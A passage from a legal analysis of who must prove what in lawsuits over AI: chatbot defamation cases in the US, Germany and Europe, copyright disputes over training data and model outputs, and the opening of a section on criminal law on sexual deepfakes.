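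Google argued that Starbuck had not identified who received the statements, had not alleged facts showing actual malice, and had not alleged a loss that counts under the law of Tennessee, where he lives. In July 2026, Judge Adams (2026) rejected all three arguments in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*. Delaware requires only that success be possible, an easier test than the federal one. Two people had approached Starbuck in 2025 after Google's AI gave them false information about him, which was enough to show who received the statements those two had read. His fear of attack was enough to allege damages. Adams left the disclaimers for later because nobody had yet shown which warning appeared to whom. She distinguished *Walters* mainly because the judge there had ruled after discovery.

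Starbuck still has a lot to prove. At the hearing, his lawyer acknowledged that finding and questioning the two people would probably be a problem. Some of the 22 statements may have reached nobody except Starbuck, and a false statement that only its subject has seen does not count as published in defamation law. Anyone who tests a chatbot by typing in their own name faces the same problem. Google had accepted, for the purposes of its motion, that an AI output can be defamatory, so the ruling does not decide whether it can.

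James Keene, whose work as an FBI operative inspired the television series *Black Bird*, is suing in federal court in Illinois. He alleges that AI Overviews described him as a murderer serving life in prison, apparently confusing him with the prisoner he had been sent to befriend. Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026) reports that the judge let part of his claim proceed in September 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) describes the amended complaint he filed in October. The court treats him as a limited public figure, meaning someone prominent only in connection with a particular subject, so he too must prove actual malice. The parties dispute whether a disclaimer appeared beside the answers. Unlike Starbuck, Keene names people who he says saw the same or similar results.

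Neither case will show what an unknown person has to prove, but a company's case may come closer. Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* describes a lawsuit by Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar installer, over a Google tool's statement that the state's attorney general had sued the company for deceptive practices. Wolf River says that the tool invented the attorney general's lawsuit and cited sources that did not support the claim, and that customers cancelled contracts. It is seeking more than $100 million. A federal court sent the case back to Minnesota's state courts in January 2026. If the judge there treats Wolf River as a private figure, it should need to prove only negligence, and the ruling would be a useful guide for private individuals, although few of them can point to cancelled contracts.

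### Fault when nobody wrote the sentence

Actual malice is a state of mind, and a language model does not have one in the sense the law requires. In American courts, a claimant who sues an organisation must therefore prove that the individuals responsible for the publication acted with actual malice. At a newspaper, that is usually a reporter or an editor. Nobody at Google decided to publish a sentence about Starbuck shooting a man, so claimants have to argue that somebody knew enough about the problem and let it continue.

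The most promising evidence of fault is that a false statement appeared again after the plaintiff complained. Starbuck complained publicly to Google in December 2023 and February 2024 about false answers from Bard, its chatbot at the time. A Google employee corresponded with him, then wrote that she had failed to help and had resigned. He sent further letters on 31 July and 12 August 2025 that reached Google's legal department, and every statement he is suing over dates from 14 August or later. Keene says that he complained to Google three times from May 2025, and that it privately apologised for an unknown error. He alleges that on 15 June 2026 an AI Overview again contained the statement that he was serving life without parole.

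American courts already accept a refusal to retract as some evidence of actual malice, as Adams pointed out, and the lawyers writing for Bloomberg Government expect judges to treat inaction after a complaint the same way. The argument has two weak points. First, a newspaper that reprints a story after a correction does so by choice, whereas a model composes each answer afresh, and its next falsehood may be different. Several of Keene's newer examples, such as "former drug-dealing kingpin", do not repeat the murder claim. Second, Starbuck's letters of July and August cannot have identified an answer from October unless Google's AI had already produced the same claim. Neither side gave the court the letters, so Adams could only say that this was possible.

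Google objected that Starbuck had not explained how it could have fixed the problem. Adams found no authority that required Starbuck to do so at this stage, but the question will return if the case reaches trial. A company that can block a person's name, as some developers have done, will find it hard to argue that it could do nothing. It therefore seems sensible to ask whether the company knew that its model was inventing crimes about this man, rather than whether it knew about each sentence. Adams also refused to assume that the legal department had no responsibility for policing the AI's output. Otherwise, companies could easily defend themselves by sending complaints to people who have no power to act on them.

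Relying on complaints makes defamation law work rather like notice-and-takedown. It gives developers a reason to respond to complaints, but it doesn't help a person whose prospective employer saw the invented answer before anyone complained.

Known error rates might fill that gap, since they show what a company knew before anybody complained. *Google Found Responsible for AI-Generated Search Results* mentions an analysis that found errors in roughly 10 per cent of AI Overviews. If one in a thousand of those errors defamed somebody (an invented figure), a million overviews would contain 100 defamatory ones. The company could be almost certain of that total, but the chance that any particular overview was defamatory would be only one in ten thousand. Actual malice concerns the particular statement, so the company won on this point in *Walters* and other public figures will probably fail too.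 Statistics suit negligence better, because Learned Hand's test counts all the harm that a precaution would prevent. A private claimant could use the 100 defamatory overviews to argue that a filter was worth its price, but would still need to show that such a filter existed and would have worked, which Walters did not try to do.

### The chatbot's "admissions"

Starbuck's third kind of evidence is the chatbot's own answers. He alleges that Google's AI admitted giving false information about him to 2,843,917 unique users and admitted a "deliberate, engineered bias" meant to damage people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Google replied that he can hardly ask a court to believe these admissions when his whole case is that the AI makes things up about him. It also suggested that manipulative prompts had produced the answers. When he first sued, PPC Land quoted a Google representative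 as saying that "if you're creative enough", a chatbot can be prompted to say something misleading.

Adams would not reject the admissions. On a motion to dismiss, she had to draw inferences in Starbuck's favour. She had so little information about what Google's AI can do that she could not rule out that it tracks its users, had counted them correctly and could examine its own design. She called the theory of deliberate bias "sensational" but let it stand until discovery. The figure of 2.8 million was important to her reasoning because it allowed her to infer that people other than Starbuck had received the 22 statements.

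Google is probably right that the admissions are weak evidence. A model describes its own programming the same way it describes somebody's criminal record, by producing plausible text. It normally has no access to a company's usage figures unless the company connects them, and an exact number does not show that anyone counted. The law of evidence should also be an obstacle for Starbuck. A company's employees can make admissions on its behalf, but software is not a person, and someone who relies on a machine's output usually has to show that the machine's process gives accurate results. Starbuck would have to prove that the model is reliable when it describes itself, even though his case depends on its being unreliable about him.

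Google's server logs would be far better evidence of how many people saw what, and Starbuck would get them through discovery. So the chatbot's admissions may matter even if no jury believes them, because they could help the complaint reach discovery. This is slightly perverse. It rewards a claimant for getting a chatbot to generate dramatic admissions, while a more scrupulous claimant who asked it nothing would have had a weaker complaint. It would be better if courts ordered companies to disclose their logs based on a screenshot and a witness.

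### Munich and Hamburg: the company's own words

German claimants have avoided most of these problems by seeking injunctions. A court can order a company to stop making an untrue statement without proof of fault, so what anyone at the company knew doesn't matter. In September 2025 the regional court in Hamburg made an interim order of this kind against xAI after Grok posted on X that Campact, a campaigning group funded by donations, received taxpayers' money. The court held xAI responsible because it had adopted the statement as its own by letting Grok post under its account.

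The regional court in Munich gave much fuller reasons in its judgment of 28 May 2026 (LG München I, 2026). Two publishing companies had found that typing the name of their online shop into Google brought up "Betrugsmasche" (scam) as a suggested search term. An AI Overview then stated that the shop was known for dubious business practices, and described subscription traps and unanswered letters. The AI had mixed the publishers up with other companies. Google argued that it was only a search engine, which under German case law has to act only when someone reports an obvious violation.

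The judges disagreed. They treated the overview as Google's own statement because it had reorganised the search results in its own words and added a connection between the companies that no source contained. Google could check the overview, at least by comparing it with the pages it drew on, whereas a search engine cannot investigate the claims of every website it lists. Applying the rule for search engines would also leave victims unable to sue the websites, which never made the claim, or to sue Google until the violation was obvious. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, describes the falsehood as ordinary but the theory of liability as unusual.

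The judgment also shows that the German burden of proof can fall on either party. Four of the AI's claims, including that the publishers demanded payment from people who had already paid and did not unlock digital content, were factual and damaging, so Google had to make a credible case that they were true. In interim proceedings, a credible case takes the place of full proof. Google submitted complaints from review sites, but the judges held that reviews by unknown users did not establish the facts, and noted that Google had not shown that it or its AI had checked them. Google lost on all four claims. The AI had also claimed that the publishers worked with a certain debt-collection firm, which is not damaging in itself, so the publishers had to show that this was false. Their sworn statement did not mention it, and they lost on that claim.

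The publishers proved what the AI had generated by submitting emails with the overviews attached and a printout of a results page, which is roughly what an ordinary person could manage. The judges rejected Google's argument that users could check the links, because the overview made sense by itself and contained no hint that it might be unreliable. They added that the feature would lose much of its value if users had to check everything. The text had since changed, but this did not help Google because the algorithm might produce the old claims again and Google had not given a binding promise with a penalty attached.

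Glyn Moody objects in Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026) that no company can make AI answers 100 per cent correct. Google could switch off AI Overviews in Germany, but a chatbot company has nothing else to offer, and some might leave countries that follow the Munich court. That risk is real, but the order covers only specific claims about two companies, and Google had been told about them in February, eight days before a new search brought up a similar overview. The judges also left open whether the duty to check begins only with a complaint. The ruling may be more vulnerable on freedom of speech. The judges gave the AI's opinions little weight because an algorithm, not a person's conviction, had produced them, and a higher court might give more weight to readers' interest in receiving information. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*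 (So, 2026) reported that Google planned to appeal and described the errors as specific and narrow.

### Data protection: the company must show accuracy

A private citizen can use European data protection law, but the publishers in Munich could not, because the law protects only human beings. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires an organisation that processes personal data to keep them accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay. The organisation must also be able to demonstrate that it complies. On the face of it, then, the company has to prove that it took care over accuracy, and the citizen does not have to prove that it was careless.

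The Austrian privacy group noyb has built two complaints against OpenAI on these rules. In April 2024 it complained to the Austrian regulator on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could not correct the date and could only block information about the person, which would have blocked accurate information too. In March 2025 noyb complained to the Norwegian regulator on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private citizen. ChatGPT had told him that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill a third and gone to prison for 21 years, mixing this with correct details about his home town and children. Holmen's case is close to that of the invented citizen in the earlier sections, except that he typed in the question himself and could not say who else had seen such an answer. That difference matters in defamation, but data protection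 law does not require publication to a third party.

Disclaimers also carry less weight here. In May 2024, a European regulators' task force on ChatGPT concluded that warning users about possible errors is useful but does not satisfy the duty of accuracy.

The burden on the company is lighter than the text suggests. In a 2022 case about search results, the EU's Court of Justice held that people who want Google to remove links to inaccurate information must show that it is manifestly inaccurate, using whatever evidence they can reasonably be expected to find. Developers will probably cite that ruling, but it rested partly on the fact that removing a link affects the website's freedom of expression and the public's access to the site. When a chatbot invents a murder, there is no publisher whose freedom needs protecting. Companies can also argue that a model stores statistical patterns, not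 a record that Holmen is a murderer, so there is nothing to correct. But the company processes his data every time it generates a sentence about him.

Filing a complaint with a regulator is free but does not produce compensation. To get compensation, the victim must go to court and prove that the company broke the regulation and that he suffered damage as a result. The damage does not have to reach a minimum level of seriousness, and the company avoids liability only if it proves that it was not responsible for the event that caused the damage. These rules are easier on claimants than German or American defamation law, although awards for distress tend to be small.

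### What the private citizen would have to prove

Suppose the employer in the invented case kept a screenshot of the answer and is willing to give it to the citizen, who sues the company that runs the chatbot. The table shows who would have to prove each point.

| Point | United States | England | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone else saw the answer | Citizen | Citizen | Citizen |
| The conviction is false or true | Citizen must prove it false if the matter is of public concern; otherwise it depends on the state | Company must prove it true | Company must prove it true |
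| Fault | Citizen, usually negligence | Not generally required | Not required for an injunction; citizen must prove it for damages |
| Harm | Citizen, unless state law presumes it | Citizen must prove serious harm to reputation | Not required for an injunction; citizen must prove it for damages |
| Accuracy under data protection law | No general equivalent | Company must be able to show it | Company must be able to show it |

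In the United States, the plaintiff would probably fail on fault. He had not complained before the employer asked the chatbot, so he cannot show that the company repeated the claim after a warning, and *Walters* suggests that he needs an expert to explain what a careful developer would have done. *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985) might help him on damages. In that case, a credit agency had falsely told five subscribers that a builder was bankrupt, and the U.S. Supreme Court allowed damages without proof of actual malice or a specific loss because the report was not a matter of public concern. A chatbot's answer to one employer looks similar, although a company could argue that crime is always a public concern.

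In an English court the citizen would not have to prove fault, and a lost job offer is good evidence of serious harm even though only one person read the answer. The dispute would more likely be about whether the company published the answer at all. In *Metropolitan International Schools v Designtechnica* (2009) the High Court held that Google was not the publisher of automatically generated extracts in its search results. The citizen would argue, as the Munich judges did, that a chatbot composes its own sentences. He normally has only a year to sue, and if the company is based abroad, he must also satisfy the court that England is clearly the most appropriate place to do so.

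Germany is the easiest of the three if he only wants the chatbot to stop. He needs the screenshot, and the company has to prove that he was convicted, which it can't do because he wasn't. To get damages, he has to prove fault, much as he would in America. German courts award money for injury to his reputation, as opposed to lost earnings, only when the violation is serious and nothing else would make up for it.

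## Copyright cases: proving copying when the developer holds the records

Unlike the citizen whom a chatbot called a fraudster, the illustrator whose drawing came out of an image model does not have to show that anyone was careless. She has to prove that she owns the drawing and that the defendant copied it.

A developer may copy an illustrator's work when it collects training data, and its model may copy the work again when it responds to a user's prompt. The illustrator has seen only the output, while the developer holds the records of the training.

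### Access and similarity

Direct evidence of copying, such as a file list or an employee's admission, is rare, so courts usually infer it. *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) sets out the American rule, under which the claimant must show that the defendant had access to the work, meaning a reasonable possibility of seeing it, and that the two works are substantially similar. For pictures, courts often ask whether an ordinary observer would find the same aesthetic appeal in both. Without evidence of access, a court will normally attribute even a close resemblance to coincidence, because independent creation is lawful. If the similarity is so striking that coincidence is implausible, the court can infer access from it.

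It ought to be easy to show that a company had access to a work if it has downloaded much of the public web. Mukherjee and Chang note that developers nevertheless argue that any overlap with a work is chance, and insist on proof that the particular work was in the training data. Some artists have had that proof because the data were public. In *Andersen v. Stability AI* (2023), a California judge let a copying claim proceed based on search results from haveibeentrained.com. The site lets artists look for their pictures in LAION, the public list of image links used to train the image model Stable Diffusion. Robert Kneschke, a German photographer, found one of his pictures in LAION's list and sued the organisation that compiled it. Nobody disputed the copying, but he lost in Hamburg because the judges applied an exception that permits copying for text and data mining.

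Few large developers now publish anything as specific as the LAION list. The EU's AI Act requires them to publish a summary of their training content, but as Mukherjee and Chang point out, the summary can be a narrative, so it need not mention any individual drawing.

### Where the training took place

Copyright is territorial, so a claimant in an English court has to prove that the copying took place in the United Kingdom. Getty Images, a photograph agency, sued Stability AI in London in 2023 over the training of Stable Diffusion. Stability asked the High Court to dismiss the training claim before trial, saying that it had trained the model abroad. The judge thought the company's evidence was strong but refused, partly because disclosure might produce more evidence. Getty dropped the claim during the trial in June 2025, acknowledging that it had no evidence of training in the UK.

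Getty could easily show that its photographs were in the training data, because some of the model's pictures carried distorted versions of its watermark. Its claim over training failed only because it could not show that the training took place in the UK. Stability said it had trained the model abroad, which was probably true. If so, moving the burden of proof would not have changed the result, because English copyright law does not cover training abroad. A British illustrator will face the same problem whenever a developer trains its models on American servers.

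Getty then argued that the model itself was an infringing copy that Stability had imported into the UK. The High Court rejected this in November 2025 because the model does not store the photographs, and Getty won only a narrow ruling on its trade marks. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* covers Getty's attempt to reverse the copyright ruling in the Court of Appeal in 2026. The appeal is about the model, so it cannot revive the abandoned training claim.

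### Song lyrics as evidence of memorisation

GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters, based its case against OpenAI on ChatGPT's answers to simple prompts for the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics in large part. In November 2025 the regional court in Munich ruled for GEMA on copyright. OpenAI did not dispute that the lyrics had been in its training data, and the judges thought them too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. They concluded that the model had memorised the lyrics and therefore contained copies of them. The exception for text and data mining did not apply, because it permits copying for analysis but not lasting storage of the work. OpenAI argued that users were responsible for the answers to their prompts. The judges disagreed, because the prompts were simple and OpenAI had chosen the data and trained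 the model. The ruling was open to appeal.

The Munich and London courts had different evidence when they reached seemingly contradictory conclusions about whether a model contains copies. The Munich judges could compare the output with the lyrics. In the London case, Getty had dropped its claim over outputs after Stability blocked the relevant prompts.

GEMA's method suits a claimant with little money, because anyone can type a prompt and save the answer. If she leaves web search on, though, the company can say that the chatbot fetched the page. The method also works better for famous works, because models tend to memorise texts and pictures that appear many times in their training data, as popular lyrics do. An illustrator's drawing may appear only once, so failing to extract it is weak evidence that the developer didn't use it.

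European law on AI outputs may become clearer. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to the EU's highest court has suggested that Google could be liable when its Gemini chatbot's answers infringe copyright. The adviser's opinion does not bind the judges.

### Fair use, and evidence of market harm

American developers often admit copying and rely on fair use, a defence that allows some copying without permission. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, especially whether it transforms the original; the nature of the work; how much the defendant took; and the effect on the market for the work. Fair use is an affirmative defence, so the defendant bears the burden of persuasion. The U.S. Supreme Court observed in *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994) that a defendant would have difficulty proving fair use without favourable evidence about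 the market.

Thirteen authors, including Richard Kadrey and Sarah Silverman, sued Meta for training its Llama models on pirated copies of their books. In June 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria granted Meta summary judgment on the training claim on fair use grounds. According to PayAuthors' summary *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026), he found the use highly transformative and said that the authors therefore had to win decisively on market harm.

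Their evidence on that was thin. They argued that Llama could reproduce their books, but tests had extracted no more than about 50 words from any of them. They also argued that Meta had deprived them of licence fees for training, which Chhabria considered circular, because such fees are due only if training without a licence is unlawful. He thought the strongest argument was market dilution, meaning that a model trained on books can flood the market with competing ones, but the authors had barely made it. *Meta copyright AI success in recent legal battles* (Sookman, 2025) quotes his conclusion that they "presented no meaningful evidence on market dilution at all". Meta's economist had compared the authors' sales before and after a Llama release and found no effect.

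Formally, Chhabria left the burden on Meta, but Meta produced evidence and the authors had none to rebut it. In practice, claimants can now lose on a defence that they do not have to disprove. A few months earlier, in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* (2025), Judge Stephanos Bibas had applied the same burden against the developer. Ross, a legal research company, had trained a rival tool on Thomson Reuters' case summaries. Bibas noted that Ross carried the burden and had not shown that a potential market for AI training data did not exist or would not suffer. So when neither side had good evidence about a market, the developer lost in *Ross* and the authors lost in *Kadrey*. The facts explain some of the difference, since Ross was building a direct competitor and its tool did not generate text. But a private claimant would much prefer the approach in *Ross*, because she cannot afford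 an economist to show market harm.

The *Kadrey* ruling binds only those thirteen authors, and Chhabria wrote that in many circumstances training on protected works without permission will be illegal. Other judges may not accept the dilution theory. Two days before Chhabria ruled, Judge William Alsup, in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, compared the authors' complaint to objecting that schools teach children to write well. The Kadrey authors have asked for permission to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, as Law360 reports in *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*.

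### Pirated books and a list of titles

Plaintiffs can often prove how a developer obtained its data more easily than they can prove market harm, because downloads leave records. Judge Alsup held in June 2025 that Anthropic's training was fair use, but that downloading millions of pirated books and keeping them in a permanent library was not. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion.

The sum makes sense given American statutory damages, which a claimant can choose instead of proving a loss. They range from $750 per infringed work to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. The final settlement list contained 482,460 works, so Anthropic faced roughly $362 million to $72 billion.

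The burden of proving copying was about as light as it can get for a private person, because no author had to prove individually that Anthropic had copied a book. The lawyers could check the downloaded files against copyright registrations, and an author could look up a title on the resulting list. The *Bartz et al v Anthropic PBC notice* told potential class members that their books might be in the datasets without their knowledge.

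To be on the list, a book needed an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent, and someone had to have registered it with the US Copyright Office within five years of publication. The registration also had to predate Anthropic's download or fall within three months of publication. The Authors Guild's *Anthropic settlement FAQ* explains that Anthropic had downloaded about 7 million copies, including duplicates. The 482,460 listed works equal about 7 per cent of that number, though the share of distinct books was higher. Many authors got nothing because a publisher had never registered their book.

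Rightsholders claimed 440,490 of the listed works, or 91 per cent, a very high rate for a class action. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) puts the payment at about $3,127 per work after fees and expenses. Where a publishing contract is still in force, the author and publisher normally split this equally, leaving the author about $1,560.

A new judge, Araceli Martínez-Olguín, gave final approval on 20 July 2026. Two groups of lawyers then appealed over fees, and a class member appealed over issues including the exclusion of unregistered books. According to the official website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement, the first payments, about 70 per cent of each award, would go out in the week of 23 November. The settlement covers past use only, and authors can still sue over anything the models produce.

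Part of the case against Meta continues because of the same kind of evidence. The remaining claim is that Meta distributed pirated books while downloading them through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system whose users upload pieces of a file as they receive it. Meta says that any uploading was part of a fair use. According to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge orders Meta to name everyone who decided to download LibGen* (2026), a judge in October 2026 ordered the company to identify everyone who took part in the decisions to download or torrent two pirate libraries. Meta must also explain how it acquired nine terabytes of pirated data that it later deleted. But a magistrate judge refused to make OpenAI and Anthropic reveal how they had used BitTorrent, as Van der Sar reports in *Rightsholders Can't Use OpenAI and Anthropic to Dismantle Meta's Seeding Defense*. Claimants in related suits had wanted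 that information to test Meta's claim that uploading was unavoidable.

### Twenty million conversations

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and other news publishers joined the suit. The case matters to individuals mainly for its rulings on disclosure. ChatGPT's logs record what the model gave users, and no outsider can reconstruct them.

In May 2025 the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, ordered OpenAI to preserve logs it would otherwise have deleted. She later told it to hand over a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI offered instead to search the sample and produce only conversations involving the publishers' work. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that Judge Sidney Stein upheld her rejection of that offer in January 2026. Conversations that have nothing to do with the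 Times could still be relevant to OpenAI's fair use defence, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). If a company claims that people mostly use its product for other purposes, records of those uses are evidence for or against the claim. OpenAI's burden of proving fair use therefore helped the publishers before anyone weighed the defence, because it widened the range of records they could demand.

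Most of those conversations belonged to people with no part in the dispute. Wang thought three protections were enough: reducing the logs from tens of billions to 20 million, removing identifying details, and limiting their use to the lawsuit with a protective order. In March 2026, she ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it installed a filter against reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Later logs capture copied text only when it got past the filter, so they understate how readily the model would have copied without it.

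OpenAI's expert found 24 instances of verbatim reproduction in the 20 million conversations, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). That is a little over one in a million, and OpenAI says the publishers' own experts found similarly small rates. This is good evidence that people do not use ChatGPT mainly to read the Times for free, but weaker evidence that copying hardly happens. The same rate would produce 12,000 copies in ten billion conversations, and a count of verbatim text leaves out close paraphrase. A single author would also be unlikely to find their own work copied in the sample. The publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works, so even if each of the 24 instances came from a different one, the chance of finding any particular article would be about one in 450,000.

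Disclosure has also supplied the kind of evidence that the *Kadrey* plaintiffs lacked. *Unsealed OpenAI emails bolster NYT copyright case* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) quotes a message in which Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, called AI products "largely substitutive" and an "existential threat" to publishers. The message does not show how many subscriptions publishers lost, but a judge deciding whether the products compete with newspapers is likely to take it seriously.

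In a July 2026 motion for sanctions, the publishers accused OpenAI of deleting logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search its training data and outputs for their work, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. A lawyer for the Daily News told the Associated Press that the company had misrepresented its ability to search (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*). If the publishers' allegations are true, a group of large newspapers with experienced lawyers needed two years to learn that a search was possible.

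Both sides have asked Stein for summary judgment, and he had not ruled by early November 2026. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) lists the organisations and individuals who support OpenAI on fair use, including the US government. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, thinks that training was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably is not.

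### Presuming that the developer used the work

Several proposals would spare claimants this search by having the court presume that a developer used a work. American patent law already has a similar rule. Suppose someone owns a patent on a process for making a chemical, and a rival imports the same chemical from a factory the owner cannot inspect. Section 295 of the patent statute lets the court presume that the factory used the patented process unless the rival proves otherwise. The table compares this rule with three proposals for AI.

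| Rule | What the claimant shows | What the court presumes | How the other side can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 295, US patent law (in force) | A substantial likelihood that the maker used the patented process, and a reasonable but unsuccessful effort to find out | The maker used it | Prove that the maker used another process |
| French Senate bill, introduced in December 2025 | An indication, from the system's development, deployment or output, that makes use of the work plausible | The AI provider used the work | Produce proof to the contrary |
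| European Parliament resolution, 2026 | The developer did not meet its transparency duties | The developer used the work for training | Prove that it did not |
| Mukherjee and Chang | A court has found the training of an earlier model unlawful, and the new model derives principally from it | The new model is tainted | Prove an independent and lawful origin, or a clean rebuild |

The French text would help the illustrator most. A near-identical output is an obvious indication. Arguably, so is a server record showing that the developer's crawler, the program that collects web pages, visited the site where she posts her work. She can get that record from her own web host, and she would not need to find any output. German courts can already do something similar in individual cases. If a claimant's account is plausible and only the defendant knows the facts, the defendant must give specifics,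 or the court may treat the account as admitted.

Under the Parliament's version, a developer can avoid the presumption by publishing a full account of its data. That version is a request to the European Commission, which alone can propose EU legislation, and does not change the law by itself. The TRAIN Act, a bill in the US Senate, would also give developers a reason to disclose. A copyright owner who believes in good faith that a developer used her work could subpoena the training records, and a court would presume copying if the developer refused.

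Mukherjee and Chang address a problem the other texts largely miss. Developers increasingly train new models on material that older models wrote. If an old model learned from pirated novels and a developer filters its output before training a successor, nobody will find the novels in the successor's data, and its answers may resemble none of them. Mukherjee and Chang call this "copyright laundering" and borrow a remedy from criminal procedure, where American courts exclude evidence that the police found through an illegal search. They would require the successor's developer to show where its model came from, because the developer can do so most easily.

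The weak point in Mukherjee and Chang's proposal is that somebody must first win a case against the earlier model. They count a model as unlawful if the developer trained it on pirated copies, even if the training would otherwise be fair use. But Anthropic settled before final judgment, and it is unclear whether Alsup's ruling would meet the requirement. An individual claimant would have to wait for someone with more money to win such a case. Mukherjee and Chang also acknowledge an objection from the law professor Mark Lemley, who has warned against condemning useful products that contain nothing infringing merely because of a wrong earlier in their history.

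### Secrets, negatives and scale

Developers treat the composition of their training data as a trade secret, and the information would be valuable to competitors. TRIPS, the treaty that sets worldwide minimum standards for patents, allows the same kind of presumption as section 295 and requires courts to protect the defendant's business secrets when it produces evidence in rebuttal. Judges already do this with protective orders that let only lawyers and experts see the material. A presumption may protect secrets better than ordinary disclosure does, because the developer can choose not to rebut it, keep its files closed and argue that its use was lawful.

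The complaint that a company would have to prove a negative is harder to answer. Fans repost drawings, crop them and change the file names, so a developer that searches its training data for the illustrator's website and finds nothing has not ruled out a copy from another source. Image-matching software finds many altered copies, but not all. The fair solution is to let the developer win if it kept proper records, ran a competent search and found nothing, because it only has to show that the work was more likely than not absent. A developer that deleted the data could not run the search and would lose, which would give companies a reason to keep their records.

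A claimant should still need some evidence pointing to the particular work to raise the presumption of copying. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer's data include 60 per cent of the drawings on the public web. If public posting alone raised the presumption, four claims in ten would be wrong, and a developer with incomplete records could not show which ones.

Large developers have shown that they can sort their data at scale. In its defence against the Times, OpenAI argues that it used a blocklist to filter out the publishers' websites. Anthropic and the authors' lawyers reduced 7 million files to fewer than half a million identified works. In November 2024 the publishers' lawyers told the court that they had spent more than 150 hours searching OpenAI's training data on computers the company provided, and that its engineers had then erased some of the results, apparently by accident.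 A developer with its own tools and staff could presumably do the same work with much less effort.

A better argument about scale is that if a U.S. court wrongly presumed copying for as many works as were on the Anthropic list, the minimum statutory damages would be $362 million, whatever the actual harm. European courts generally award something close to a lost licence fee, so an error there costs less. A presumption of use is therefore safer in France than it would be in the United States, unless Congress also limited the damages. It would also help American claimants less, because the Kadrey plaintiffs lost on market harm rather than copying, and none of these proposals includes a presumption of market harm.

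### What the illustrator can prove alone

She can prove that the drawing is hers with dated files and sketches. OpenAI disputes the publishers' ownership and registration of millions of articles, but she has to prove these for only one drawing. She can show similarity with the stranger's prompt and the image it produced, if the stranger shares them. If the match is almost line for line, she may not need to prove access. If she does, a page showing that the drawing was public before training began would be a reasonable start, and a search of a public dataset might settle the question. A fair use defence is also weaker for a near copy of a drawing than for training, because a near copy can replace the original. The company may argue that the stranger did the copying by typing the prompt. The Munich judges rejected that argument, and American courts have not settled it.

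In the United States, an artist who registered her drawing before the copying began, or within three months of publishing it, can claim at least $750 without proving a loss, and perhaps her lawyer's fees. Otherwise she has to prove what she lost, say $2,000 in commissions, or what the company earned from her picture. She could take a claim of up to $30,000 to the Copyright Claims Board, a small-claims tribunal, without a lawyer, but the defendant can opt out.

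An illustrator who sues alone has little chance of proving that a developer trained on her drawing if the model never reproduces it. She also could not show how often the model produces her work for other people. American courts limit discovery to what is proportionate to the dispute, and a judge is unlikely to order a developer to hand over 20 million logs for a $2,000 claim. Nor can she pay for the economic study of image commissions needed to prove market dilution. A group can spread those costs over thousands of members and request the developer's whole list of images.

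Illustrators will find it harder to form such a group than authors did. Law360 reported in *Meta Staves Off 3D Artist's AI Training Suit, For Now* that a judge had dismissed a 3D artist's proposed class action against Meta but allowed the artist to try again. The suit alleged that Meta had stripped copyright information from art it used for training. The lawyers in *Bartz* could use ISBNs and registrations to match each file with an owner. A drawing on a personal website usually has neither, so even with the developer's list, someone would have to work out who drew each image.

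## Sexual deepfakes: who must prove consent, authorship and intent

The student who finds a sexual deepfake of herself on a social network can report the classmate who made it to the police, sue him, or sue the company that built the tool. Intimate-image cases often depend on the defendant's intent and knowledge and on whether she consented, whereas copyright liability mostly does not depend on whether the copier meant harm.

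### What prosecutors have to prove

In a criminal case, the student is a witness and has no burden of proof. Prosecutors must prove every element of the offence beyond reasonable doubt.

The US Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, made it a federal crime to publish a "digital forgery", a software-made intimate image of an identifiable person that a reasonable viewer could not tell from a real one. In England and Wales, sharing such an image has been an offence since January 2024, and creating or requesting one has been a separate offence since February 2026. The table covers adult victims.

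| Element | Take It Down Act | England: sharing | England: creating or requesting |
|---|---|---|---|
| The act | Prosecution: the accused knowingly published the forgery online | Prosecution: he intentionally shared an image that shows, or appears to show, her in an intimate state | Prosecution: he intentionally made the image or asked for it |
| Consent | Prosecution: she did not consent to publication | Prosecution: she did not consent | Prosecution: she did not consent |
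| His belief about consent | The Act does not mention it | Prosecution: he did not reasonably believe she consented | Same as for sharing |
| Intent or harm | Prosecution: he intended harm, or publication caused it | Neither for the basic offence; more serious versions require an intent to distress her or a sexual motive | Neither |
| Defences | Exceptions such as good-faith reports to the police | Reasonable excuse, which the accused must prove | Reasonable excuse, which the accused must prove |

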